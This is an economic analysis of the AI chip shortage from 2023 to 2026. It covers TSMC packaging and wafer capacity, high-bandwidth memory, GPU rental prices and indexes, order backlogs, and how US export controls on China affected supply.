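On TSMC's July 2023 earnings call (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023), chief executive C. C. Wei said the company had no trouble making AI processors but could not package enough of them. He also said that AI processors for servers brought in only about 6% of revenue. Demand for almost everything else was weak, so TSMC had spare wafer capacity and expected its revenue for the year to fall by about 10%. CoWoS, the process TSMC used to package AI chips, had been a small business compared with wafer production, and the vast majority of CoWoS orders were now for AI chips.

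3D InCites reported that TSMC could package about 8,000 wafers a month with CoWoS in mid-2023 and planned to reach 11,000 by the end of the year. Nvidia had reportedly booked 40% of the capacity for the coming year and was working toward more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. At about 30 modules per wafer, 400,000 H100s a quarter would take about 4,400 wafers a month, or 40% of the planned 11,000. Nvidia could not go much beyond its target unless TSMC expanded faster or took capacity from other customers.

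That September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told the newspaper Nikkei that the company was trying to meet about 80% of its customers' needs. He said TSMC was short of CoWoS capacity, not of the chips themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC: Shortage of Nvidia's AI GPUs to Persist for 1.5 Years*. Demand for CoWoS had unexpectedly tripled in a year. Liu expected the shortage to ease in early 2025, about 18 months later.

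The 80% figure may overstate the shortage, because it is a share of what customers asked for, and customers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. Wei made a similar point three years later in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), saying that he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth".

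Nvidia vice-president Charlie Boyle blamed packaging, as TSMC did, and denied that Nvidia had misjudged demand, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023). Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so. TSMC's account is more convincing because TSMC was admitting that its own operation was delaying customers.

TSMC promised to double CoWoS capacity in 2024. 3D InCites forecast 14,500 to 16,600 wafers a month by the end of that year. TrendForce expected 12,000 a month at the end of 2023 and growth of 30 to 40% in 2024, which comes to about 16,000.

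### High-bandwidth memory and its three makers

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the next scarcest component in 2023. To make a stack, a manufacturer forms vertical connections through thin memory chips, piles up eight or twelve of them and bonds them with heat and pressure. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer came out right 99% of the time, about 92% of eight-layer stacks would work, compared with 89% of twelve-layer stacks.

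SK Hynix began making HBM3, the version in most H100s, in June 2022. A year later, it was still the only company shipping HBM3 in volume, with more than 95% of the market, according to 3D InCites. Samsung expected to start in the second half of 2023. Micron was furthest behind because it had invested in a competing design, the Hybrid Memory Cube, and switched to HBM only in 2018.

Memory per chip was also rising. The H100 had 80 gigabytes of HBM and AMD's MI300X had 192, so HBM output had to grow faster than the number of AI chips. Memory makers were already increasing output, though, and 3D InCites, drawing on the research firm SemiAnalysis, still considered CoWoS the main bottleneck.

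### Why supply grew slowly

Nvidia had arranged much of its 2023 production before ChatGPT was released. Pascal roughly estimated that chip designers reserve factory capacity a year or more ahead and that an H100 takes about six months to make, package and test. On that schedule, TSMC would have started making the H100s sold in summer 2023 around the beginning of that year, using capacity Nvidia had reserved in early 2022.

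TSMC had space for more packaging, but it still had to buy, install and tune the machines. In June 2023 it opened a plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, with room to package perhaps a million wafers a year by several methods. That is about 83,000 a month, ten times its CoWoS output at the time. TrendForce made its 2024 forecast conditional on the equipment being in place, and Clarke lists wet-processing machines and interposers as other possible shortages. TSMC also announced a new $2.9 billion packaging plant near Miaoli, which would take even longer to be ready.

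Nvidia looked for other companies to do the packaging, including Samsung, Amkor and the Taiwanese firm SPIL. A new supplier first has to show that enough of its packages work, and TrendForce reported that Samsung would get orders only if Nvidia approved its results. Nvidia had good reason to be careful, because a failed package can destroy a GPU worth tens of thousands of dollars.

TSMC also had reason not to build too much. It was coming out of an industry-wide glut, and in 2023 it expected AI processors to grow from 6% of revenue to a little over 10% in five years. That forecast was far too low. AI accelerators alone brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's 2025 revenue, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The 2023 forecast had also counted central processors used for AI, so the error was even larger than the difference between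 these percentages.

Buyers made the shortage worse by ordering early. One cloud executive described to Pascal a cycle in which companies hoarded GPUs as protection against competitors, leaving fewer for everyone else. Some companies reserved chips for products that might never find customers.

### What limits supply in 2026

TSMC has expanded CoWoS far beyond its 2023 plans. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts capacity at an estimated 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about sixteen times the mid-2023 level, and says TSMC plans 260,000 by 2028. Before late 2025, GPU rental companies had enough spare GPUs to compete on price, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Then demand for AI agents, which work through long tasks and use far more computing power than chatbots, helped use up the spare GPUs.

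Packaging is in short supply again. Wei said in July 2026 that it was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". One reason is that packages have become larger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the size of the largest pattern a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, and a wafer holds fewer than half as many of these as it does H100 packages. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported that equipment deliveries were taking up to eight months and that TSMC was considering a price rise, which the company had not confirmed.

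Customers have more alternatives to TSMC's packaging than in 2023, so they depend on it somewhat less, but packaging is still in short supply. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outside packaging companies are adding capacity. Wei welcomed a competing method from Intel because a chip that Intel packages can still use a TSMC wafer.

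Wafers, which were plentiful in 2023, are now scarce too. The H100 used TSMC's 5-nanometer family of processes (the number names a generation of technology and is not a measurement). Apple, formerly a big customer for that family, was moving to 3-nanometer chips, which freed capacity. AI chips have since moved to 3 nanometers as well, where they compete with phone processors and with the central processors that run AI agents. *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reports that TSMC's output reached 175,000 3-nanometer wafers a month and still fell short of demand. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the newer 2-nanometer process was also in short supply by September.

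A wafer shortage takes longer to fix than a packaging shortage. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer work, which adds output sooner, but most of the extra output has to come from new factories. *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's investor call, reports that in October 2026 the company announced another 3-nanometer plant in Tainan, Taiwan, which will not begin mass production until the first half of 2028. TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to a report on the same call, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (Park, 2026).

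The memory shortage has spread from HBM to the ordinary memory in servers, phones and computers. Manufacturers make both from the same kind of memory chip, so a factory that makes more HBM has less capacity for the rest. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for DDR5, the standard server memory, were heading toward five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised AI server prices by much more than their own costs had risen, and some data-center operators delayed or dropped their plans. Memory has become so profitable that Wei said he was jealous of one memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with 67.7% for TSMC.

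Electric power is harder to judge. In January 2026 Wei asked the big cloud companies whether they would have enough of it. They told him that they had started planning for it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. But they were also pressing him to expand, which gave them a reason to play down other problems. TSMC later sent its own teams to check US data centers and said in October that construction and power supply looked good. SemiAnalysis, however, reported rising prices for gas turbines and data-center space. Large companies that planned years ahead may have the power they need while newer ones struggle to get it.

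Financing matters more than it did in 2023 because the projects are much larger. SemiAnalysis describes how neoclouds pay for them. An AI developer signs a contract to rent a cluster, often of tens of thousands of GPUs, for four or five years, and the neocloud borrows against the promised rent to buy the chips. Sometimes a large cloud company signs the contract and sublets the cluster to the developer, because lenders trust the cloud company to pay. Short rentals to small customers cannot support this kind of loan, so new clusters go mainly to a few large AI developers.

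TSMC is taking a similar risk with its own money. It spent $29.8 billion on factories and equipment in 2024 and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. When an analyst asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei answered, "I'm also very nervous about it." In October, chip companies' shares fell in Asia as investors worried about rising interest rates and whether AI companies could keep paying for data centers. TSMC responded that it had taken its customers' finances and power supply into account and still expected demand to exceed what it could make.

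## What happened to cloud prices, waiting times and order backlogs?

Most AI developers rent their chips, usually at a price per GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour. A one-year H100 rental cost about $3 per GPU-hour in 2023, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. These prices understate both shortages, because at the worst times many buyers could not find chips to rent.

### How companies sell GPU time

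SemiAnalysis, which surveys this market and also arranges some of its deals, groups rentals by how long the customer commits. There are four main kinds:

- On-demand: the customer starts and stops when it likes and pays a posted hourly price.
- Spot, also called interruptible: the customer pays less, but the provider can take the GPU back at short notice. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found that in November 2026 spot rentals typically cost 46% less than on-demand for a group of GPUs that includes the H100. The discount suits jobs that save their progress often.
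- Contracts of three months to three years: the customer reserves a fixed number of GPUs at a negotiated price and typically pays about 25% in advance. Most one-year customers are not big AI developers, but the big developers turn to this market when they run short, so one-year prices react quickly to a shortage.
- Deals of four or five years: a large AI developer takes a whole cluster, often before it is running. A 50-megawatt deal covers about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, part of the Blackwell generation.

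Most spending on cloud GPUs is through contracts with private prices. Providers' websites mainly list prices for on-demand rental, which often uses capacity left over from those contracts.

On-demand prices also react slowly to demand. A provider sets a price, leaves it alone for months and watches what share of its GPUs is in use. If that share rises from 70% to 95%, the posted price stays the same and new customers find it harder to get a GPU. The provider raises the price only once it is confident that its GPUs will stay in use at the higher price. In early 2026 on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU, and existing customers kept theirs even after prices rose, so new customers could not get a GPU at the posted price.

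### H100 prices since 2023

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the longest set of comparable figures. The table shows H100 prices in dollars per GPU-hour. The ranges cover the middle half of the prices SemiAnalysis found, and the composite is its weighted average of prices across the cloud market.

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
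| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | – | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 2.50–3.00 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | Sold out | 2.83 |
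| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | Sold out | – |

The midpoint price for one-year H100 contracts fell 44%, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose 38% to $2.35 by March 2026. Most of the industry had expected the arrival of Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply, to keep pushing H100 prices down. Instead, some customers renewed two- and three-year-old H100 contracts at the original price, a few of them until 2028.

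In late 2023 the composite was more than twice the one-year contract price, probably because it gives the most weight to the biggest clouds, which charged the most. Amazon charged about $12.30 per H100-hour on demand when it launched its H100 servers in 2023, and it cut that price by about 44% in June 2025. The composite did not reflect the new shortage. It fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while one-year contract prices rose by more than a third.

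The autumn 2026 figures come from other series. Two are from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rest are from Sarı's index, including an August figure quoted on the blog of Akash Network, which sells GPU rentals.

| Date in 2026 | Dollars per H100-hour | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 3.38 | Median posted on-demand price | Sarı, via Akash Network |
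| October 16 | 2.74 | Completed rentals from neoclouds | EconoTimes |
| October 12–18 | 3.53 | Median of 36 advertised on-demand prices | EconoTimes |
| Early November | 3.92 | Median posted on-demand price | Sarı |
| Early November | 3.26 | Median posted price for reserved GPUs, all contract lengths | Sarı |

Only the August figure and the $3.92 for November belong to the same series, and they show a rise of 16% in three months. The index of completed rentals also rose, by 4.6% in the 30 days to October 16. The $3.26 for reserved GPUs in November isn't directly comparable with the $2.40 midpoint for one-year contracts in April, so the difference doesn't show that contract prices rose by another third. The November figure uses advertised prices and mixes contracts of different lengths.

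### Why the indexes disagree

Two indexes can differ because they cover different sellers. On November 5, 2026, Sarı found on-demand H200s listed at prices from $2.09 per GPU-hour at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft. An index that includes Microsoft will be higher than one that leaves it out, and an index can move when a provider joins or drops out, even if nobody changes a price. The indexes behind the futures contracts described in CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* exclude the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, while SemiAnalysis gives them the most weight.

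Indexes also differ in whether they record asking prices or the prices buyers pay. Asking prices are easy to collect, but many of the listed GPUs are not available. Sarı could confirm that GPUs were available for only 30% of H100 listings and, for the two main Blackwell chips, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings. For many of the others, the provider didn't say whether GPUs were available. Listings for the same chip may also differ in memory, in the links between chips and in the number of GPUs per server.

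The largest deals appear in almost none of these figures. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), addressed this in August 2026, after several exchanges announced plans for futures on GPU prices. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which buyers and sellers mostly set prices in private, one deal at a time. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) add in *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* that some indexes rely partly on prices that providers post themselves, so a provider with a stake in a futures contract could change its posted price to move the index.

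S&P Global, which already publishes benchmark prices for oil and gas, launched its own series of GPU rental prices on December 1, 2026. It publishes separate daily prices for on-demand and interruptible rental of the H100, H200, B200 and B300, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). The series is too new to show a trend.

### Blackwell prices and the value of a short contract

Blackwell prices rose faster than H100 prices in 2026. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) cites data from the GPU marketplace Ornn showing that the spot price of a B200 rose from $2.31 per GPU-hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. The gap between the B200 and the H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80, so the H200 must have risen too, from about $2.03 to $3.15. Around the same time, SemiAnalysis saw customers competing to pay Amazon $14 for spot B200s.

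Posted on-demand prices were still rising in the autumn. Between August and November, Sarı's median price rose from $6.22 to $7.99 for the B200 and from $7.98 to $9.32 for the B300. Akash Network had forecast that prices for newer chips might rise 10 to 20% in 2027, but the B200's median had already risen 28% by November.

The B200 lost some of its cost advantage as a result. At 16 bits it has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed. In August it cost 1.84 times as much to rent, which made each operation about 19% cheaper than on an H100. By November it cost 2.04 times as much, and the saving had fallen to about 10%.

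Short contracts for new chips became far more expensive than long ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, collected figures from company disclosures on what data-center operators earn per megawatt of capacity each year:

- about $40 million on CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months
- over $20 million on recent three-year contracts at IREN, another neocloud
- $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts

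SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 GB300s. That is about 480 per megawatt, which supply 4.2 million GPU-hours a year. On that estimate, the short contracts cost about $9.50 per GPU-hour, close to the posted on-demand price of a B300, and the five-year contracts cost $2.30 to $4.45. These figures are rough because the contracts cover different chips and services.

Some of the difference comes from when the companies signed. The cheapest of the five-year contracts, between IREN and Microsoft, dates from November 2025, when H100 rentals were near their lowest price. Long contracts don't always cost less. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the on-demand price to secure GPUs for the future, which makes sense if the on-demand price had not caught up with demand.

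A data-center operator might accept a quarter of the short-term price in return for predictable income that it could borrow against. Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the cost of building at about $50 million per megawatt. Before running costs, an operator earning $40 million a year would recover that in 15 months, but it would have to find a new customer every few months. At $9.7 million a year, recovering the cost would take just over five years.

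### What one training run would cost to rent

Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took 30.84 million H100-hours. Meta used its own chips, but the same run can be priced at the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts:

- October 2025: 30.84 million × $1.70 = $52.4 million
- March 2026: 30.84 million × $2.35 = $72.5 million

The same work would have cost $20 million more five months later. It would have cost $94 million at the early 2023 price of $3.05.

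These totals cover only the final run. Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs, and at that size the run takes about 80 days. A developer with a one-year contract also pays for the other 285 days. For 16,000 H100s, the full year would cost $238 million at the October 2025 price and $329 million at the March 2026 price. A 25% advance payment would be $60 million or $82 million. A large AI company can use the remaining days for experiments or to serve its customers, but a start-up that wants to train one model may have no such use for them.

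### How long buyers waited

In August 2023, a company that wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s had almost nowhere to rent them. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* reports that Microsoft's and Google's clouds were effectively out of capacity and Amazon's was close. An anonymous contact said that Microsoft was making its own employees queue for GPUs.

Buyers also faced long waits for H100s, but analysts at the bank UBS estimated in February 2024 that the wait had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months. That April, the head of Dell's business in Taiwan put the wait at 8–12 weeks. Rental prices were falling over the same months, which suggests that supply was catching up with demand for the H100.

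By then, many buyers were waiting for Blackwell instead. In October 2024, Morgan Stanley analysts met with Nvidia's management and reported that Blackwell chips were sold out for the next 12 months.

By spring 2026, renters were waiting for both Blackwell and older chips. SemiAnalysis reported that new Blackwell clusters would not be ready until June or July, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Someone who started looking in April faced a wait of at least four months. This was a wait for rented capacity, so it can't be compared directly with the 2023 delivery times for H100 servers. Older chips were also hard to rent, because most providers had no H100s or H200s coming off contract.

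### Backlogs

A backlog is what companies have contracted to sell but not yet delivered. Cloud companies report the revenue their customers have promised them. Nvidia reports what it has promised to buy from its suppliers, which shows how much it expects to sell.

Those promises grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing of November 17, 2026. A similar figure in January 2024 was about $16 billion. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the total at $540 billion, including commitments to customers.

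Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-center revenue for that quarter, more than double that of a year earlier. Its total revenue was $115.8 billion and its gross margin 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of purchases. Nvidia evidently plans to sell much more per quarter, pay more for parts, or both. It would also bear much of the loss if demand fell. When the market for gaming cards collapsed in 2022, it took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for stock it no longer expected to sell.

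Cloud companies' backlogs had grown very large by the end of 2025. Microsoft reported $625 billion of contracted commercial revenue, more than twice as much as a year earlier. About 45% of it came from OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business reported a backlog of $244 billion and Google's reported $240 billion. CoreWeave's backlog rose from $15.1 billion to $66.8 billion over the year.

Adding these figures together would exaggerate the demand for GPUs. The hyperscalers' totals include ordinary storage, databases and, at Microsoft, office software. Because the hyperscalers sublet some neocloud clusters, the same chips can also appear in two companies' backlogs. A five-year contract adds five times as much as a one-year contract for the same number of GPUs, so some of the growth comes from customers committing for longer because they are afraid of running out. Microsoft's figure also depends heavily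 on whether one customer can pay.

### Who went without

In 2023, while Nvidia was rationing H100s, start-ups that got them from neoclouds typically signed three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million for a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. This let them start work early, but a company that had locked in 1,000 H100s at $3.05 per GPU-hour was paying about $12 million a year more than a rival that signed for the same number in October 2025 at $1.70.

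In 2026, companies that already had long contracts had the advantage. The big AI developers took most of the large new clusters and also renewed their contracts for older H100s and H200s, so those chips never came back on the market for smaller customers. Some of the biggest neoclouds stopped renting out single servers of eight GPUs. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a tiny order for a big AI company, half the providers it asked had none available. Some customers with spare GPUs split up their clusters and sublet them.

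At the March 2026 price, renting 64 H100s for a year cost $1.3 million, with about $330,000 due in advance. A well-funded start-up could afford that if it could find the chips, but it is a lot for a university research group, which usually depends on grants and can't easily commit to several years of payments. The gap between universities and companies was already wide in 2024, when the Washington Post reported that Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 GPUs for all its work. Meta was aiming for 350,000 H100s by the end of that year.

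The US government hopes that financial markets can help. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended improving the market for computing power so that start-ups and academics could get large-scale access to it, and the CFTC cited that plan in its request. Each futures contract that CME Group plans to offer covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month, and pays out in cash. A start-up that had bought such futures before prices rose in 2026 would have received money to offset its higher rent, but it would still have had to find the GPUs. It might not have received much at first, because CME's contracts follow on-demand prices, which can stay flat for months after there are no GPUs left to rent.

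## Did the controls worsen the shortage or ease it?

US export controls slightly eased the chip shortage for buyers outside China when the rules cut off most sales to China, as in October 2023. They did not ease it while Nvidia could sell China weaker chips, because those chips used the same packaging and memory. Chinese companies that feared the next rule also ordered early, which temporarily left fewer chips for everyone else. These effects were small compared with the growth in worldwide demand and Nvidia's output.

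### A worked example

Suppose manufacturers can make 100 AI chips a year, and Chinese companies buy 20 of them. If the US government bans sales to China, other buyers get 100 chips instead of 80, or 25% more.

How far the price falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. At an elasticity of −1, buyers spend the same total at any price. If chips cost $100 each before the ban, buyers outside China spent $8,000 on 80 chips. After the ban, the same $8,000 buys 100 chips at $80 each, a 20% drop. If buyers care less about price, with an elasticity of −0.5, the price has to fall by 36% before they will buy all 100.

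The result is different if the seller redesigns the chip to get under the legal limits. If each China-specific chip needs as much packaging and memory as the chip it replaces, and Chinese companies still buy 20, other buyers still get 80 and pay $100.

Chinese companies may also expect a ban next year and buy 30 chips this year instead of 20. Other buyers then get only 70 and pay about $114.

| Case | Chips for China | Chips for others | Price |
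|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 20 | 80 | $100 |
| Full ban | 0 | 100 | $80 |
| China-specific chips | 20 | 80 | $100 |
| Year before an expected ban | 30 | 70 | $114 |

If the ban comes, other buyers get 100 chips in the second year and 170 over the two years, ten more than without controls. If it never comes and Chinese companies use up their extra stock before buying more, other buyers get 70 in the first year and 90 in the second, the same total of 160 as without controls.

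Nvidia rations its chips, and SemiAnalysis found that neither Nvidia nor TSMC had raised prices much in the 2026 boom, although memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. An export ban would therefore mostly shorten the wait for new chips, and any fall in price would be easier to see in chip rental prices.

Over many years, a ban could also reduce supply, because Chinese orders would have helped pay for new factories. There is little sign of this so far. Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers reached $390 billion in October 2026, when licensed sales to China were about 2% of its data-center revenue.

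### China's share of Nvidia's sales

The table uses Nvidia's financial reports. The last row uses the $2.4 billion of licensed sales reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The figures exclude smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

| Period | Data-center revenue | China's share | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
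| Year to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | 19% | $2.9 billion |
| Year to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | 14% | $6.7 billion |
| Quarter to October 2023 | $14.5 billion | 20–25%, including other newly restricted countries | $2.9–3.6 billion |
| Quarter to January 2024 | $18.4 billion | About 5% | About $0.9 billion |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $39.1 billion | 12% (H20 only) | $4.6 billion |
| Quarter to October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 0.1% (H20 only) | $0.05 billion |
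| Quarter to October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 2% (licensed chips only) | $2.4 billion |

The October 2022 rule did not free any chips for other buyers. Nvidia's data-center sales to China more than doubled in the fiscal year that began three months later, despite falling sharply in the last quarter. China's share of Nvidia's data-center sales fell only because sales elsewhere grew faster. Nvidia was selling China the A800 and H800, and every H800 used packaging and memory that could have gone into an H100.

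The October 2023 rule is a better test of a full ban, because Nvidia had no replacement ready. On the day BIS announced it, Nvidia told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because worldwide demand was so strong. In November it forecast that the lost sales would be "more than offset by strong growth in other regions".

That forecast was right. From one quarter to the next, sales to China and the other restricted countries fell by roughly $2.0 billion to $2.7 billion, while sales everywhere else rose by $5.9 billion to $6.6 billion. Even if every chip no longer sold to the restricted countries went to another customer, those chips would account for at most about two-fifths of the increase. The rest came mainly from higher output.

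The wait for an H100 also fell, from 8–11 months to 3–4 months by February 2024, according to the UBS estimate. If Chinese orders made up a fifth to a quarter of the queue, removing them would have cut the wait only to about 6–9 months, so most of the improvement must have had other causes, such as TSMC's expansion of CoWoS packaging or customers canceling duplicate orders they had placed with several suppliers.

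### Buying ahead of the next rule

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. Of that, $1 billion was for about 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year, and $4 billion was for chips to be delivered in 2024.

These orders made the 2023 shortage slightly worse. If TSMC could fit as many A800s on a wafer as H100s, packaging 100,000 of them would take about 3,300 wafers, less than two weeks of its CoWoS output in mid-2023. Some of the A800s would also have gone to China without any fear of a ban.

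The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Nvidia had filled that year's Chinese orders and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the new rule took effect. The US government then applied the rule immediately, and Nvidia faced the possibility of having to cancel up to $5 billion of orders. That was about a third of its data-center revenue for one quarter in 2023, but only 4% of the total for the year to January 2025.

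Some Chinese companies had bought enough chips by then to keep working. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2023 that the company had enough H800s to develop at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model.

The pattern repeated with the H20. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia's accounts make this plausible. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the April 2025 stop, could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter, and estimated lost sales of about $8 billion in the following quarter, for a total of about $15.1 billion.

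It happened again in November 2026, when a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive made Chinese companies expect tougher controls. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, says a large Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to reserve overseas capacity, and smaller AI developers were considering the same. Inside China, traders began stockpiling restricted chips. The companies were particularly worried about a bill that would give the Commerce Department power over remote access. The House of Representatives had passed it by 369 votes to 22 that January.

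### What the H20 took from other buyers

An H20 uses about as much silicon and packaging as an H100 but has more memory (96 gigabytes instead of 80). If memory is the scarce part, selling China H20s leaves other buyers slightly worse off than selling it the same number of H100s. In the example above, 20 H20s would use as much memory as 24 H100s, so other buyers would get 76 chips instead of 80 and pay about $105.

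The H20 also wastes some of the industry's capacity. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so 80 H100s and 20 H20s together do as much arithmetic as 83 H100s. The waste is smaller when the chips run trained models, because the H20's fast memory helps.

In July 2024 the Financial Times cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s, worth $12 billion, in the following months. At 30 chips per wafer, packaging a million H20s would take about 33,000 CoWoS wafers, or two to three months of TSMC's output at the rates analysts had forecast for 2024. TSMC could have used that capacity to package a million H100s instead.

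When the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, it was easier for Nvidia to reuse unfinished materials in other products than to sell finished chips elsewhere. Nvidia first expected to write off $5.5 billion, but the charge came to $4.5 billion because it could reuse some materials. Over the next quarter, it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. According to The Information, Jensen Huang said in July that TSMC had already switched the H20's production lines to other products and that making new H20s from scratch could take nine months.

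A sudden ban helps other buyers only after some delay. Factories can switch to making chips those buyers want, but much of the stock already built for China may sit unused.

### The dispute over who should get chips first

The GAIN AI Act, a bill that some US senators proposed in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Sellers would also have had to certify that they had no American orders waiting.

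The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defense bill that October. Microsoft supported it publicly, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud business did so privately. Both companies buy Nvidia chips in bulk and compete with Chinese cloud companies, so they had commercial reasons to support it in addition to any national security concerns.

Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve other countries, and that the bill tried to solve "a problem that does not exist". It said it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay, and that H20 sales had no effect on its supply of other chips.

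That was plausible for H20s already in stock but is harder to accept for newly made ones. The H20 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use different versions of CoWoS, but Huang had said in January 2025 that Nvidia would convert capacity from the older version to the newer one. Nvidia could not convert any capacity it kept for the H20 to make Blackwell chips.

Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defense bill in December 2025. President Trump announced the H200 sales at almost the same time, and the dispute moved to that chip. Reuters reported later that month that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, and that Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock and had asked TSMC to make more. Nvidia said that licensed sales to China would have "no impact" on its ability to supply American customers.

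The 700,000 chips in stock would delay American buyers only if they wanted H200s, and at the time Nvidia could argue that most wanted Blackwell chips. By March 2026, though, renters were struggling to find even small numbers of H100s or H200s, so many American companies would probably have taken the stock if they had somewhere to install it.

The other 1.3 million H200s would have needed new production. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and each B300 has 288, so the memory in 1.3 million H200s would be enough for about 640,000 B300s. TSMC would also have needed to package the H200s, but that would take only about ten days at the rate it expects to reach by the end of 2026. Memory was therefore a stronger reason than packaging to expect a delay.

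BIS put a version of the Senate's idea into its January 2026 license terms, which require exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. Outsiders would find this certification hard to check, because Nvidia decides how to allocate its chips and most of its contracts are private.

China's own restrictions then kept most of the H200s out of use. If the report of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong is accurate, those chips together have about three times the peak speed of Colossus in March 2025. Neither Chinese nor American companies were using them, so for at least a few months the policy made the worldwide shortage slightly worse.

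### November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS announced that data centers would need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement took effect three days later. Chinese companies had competed with everyone else for GPUs in Southeast Asia. If a ban frees supply for other buyers, GPU rents outside China should fall, and smuggled chips inside China should become more expensive.

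Prices did move that way. The table combines figures from a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), and three other sources. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, gives the rental prices from SpaceX and from the GPU marketplace Ornn. The last row compares prices from Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and Stan (2026), *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*.

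| Price | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| B300 rental, Liquid Compute index | End of October to November 24 | $7.72 to $7.19 per GPU-hour (−7%) |
| B300 completed rentals, Ornn | From mid-October | −24% |
| H200 completed rentals, Ornn | From early November | −16% |
| B200 completed rentals, Ornn | From early November | −9% |
| SpaceX's asking price for small Blackwell clusters | Late November | About $15–15.50 to $10–12 per GPU-hour |
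| B300 servers on China's grey market | November 9 to November 25 | $2.8 million to as much as $3.4 million |

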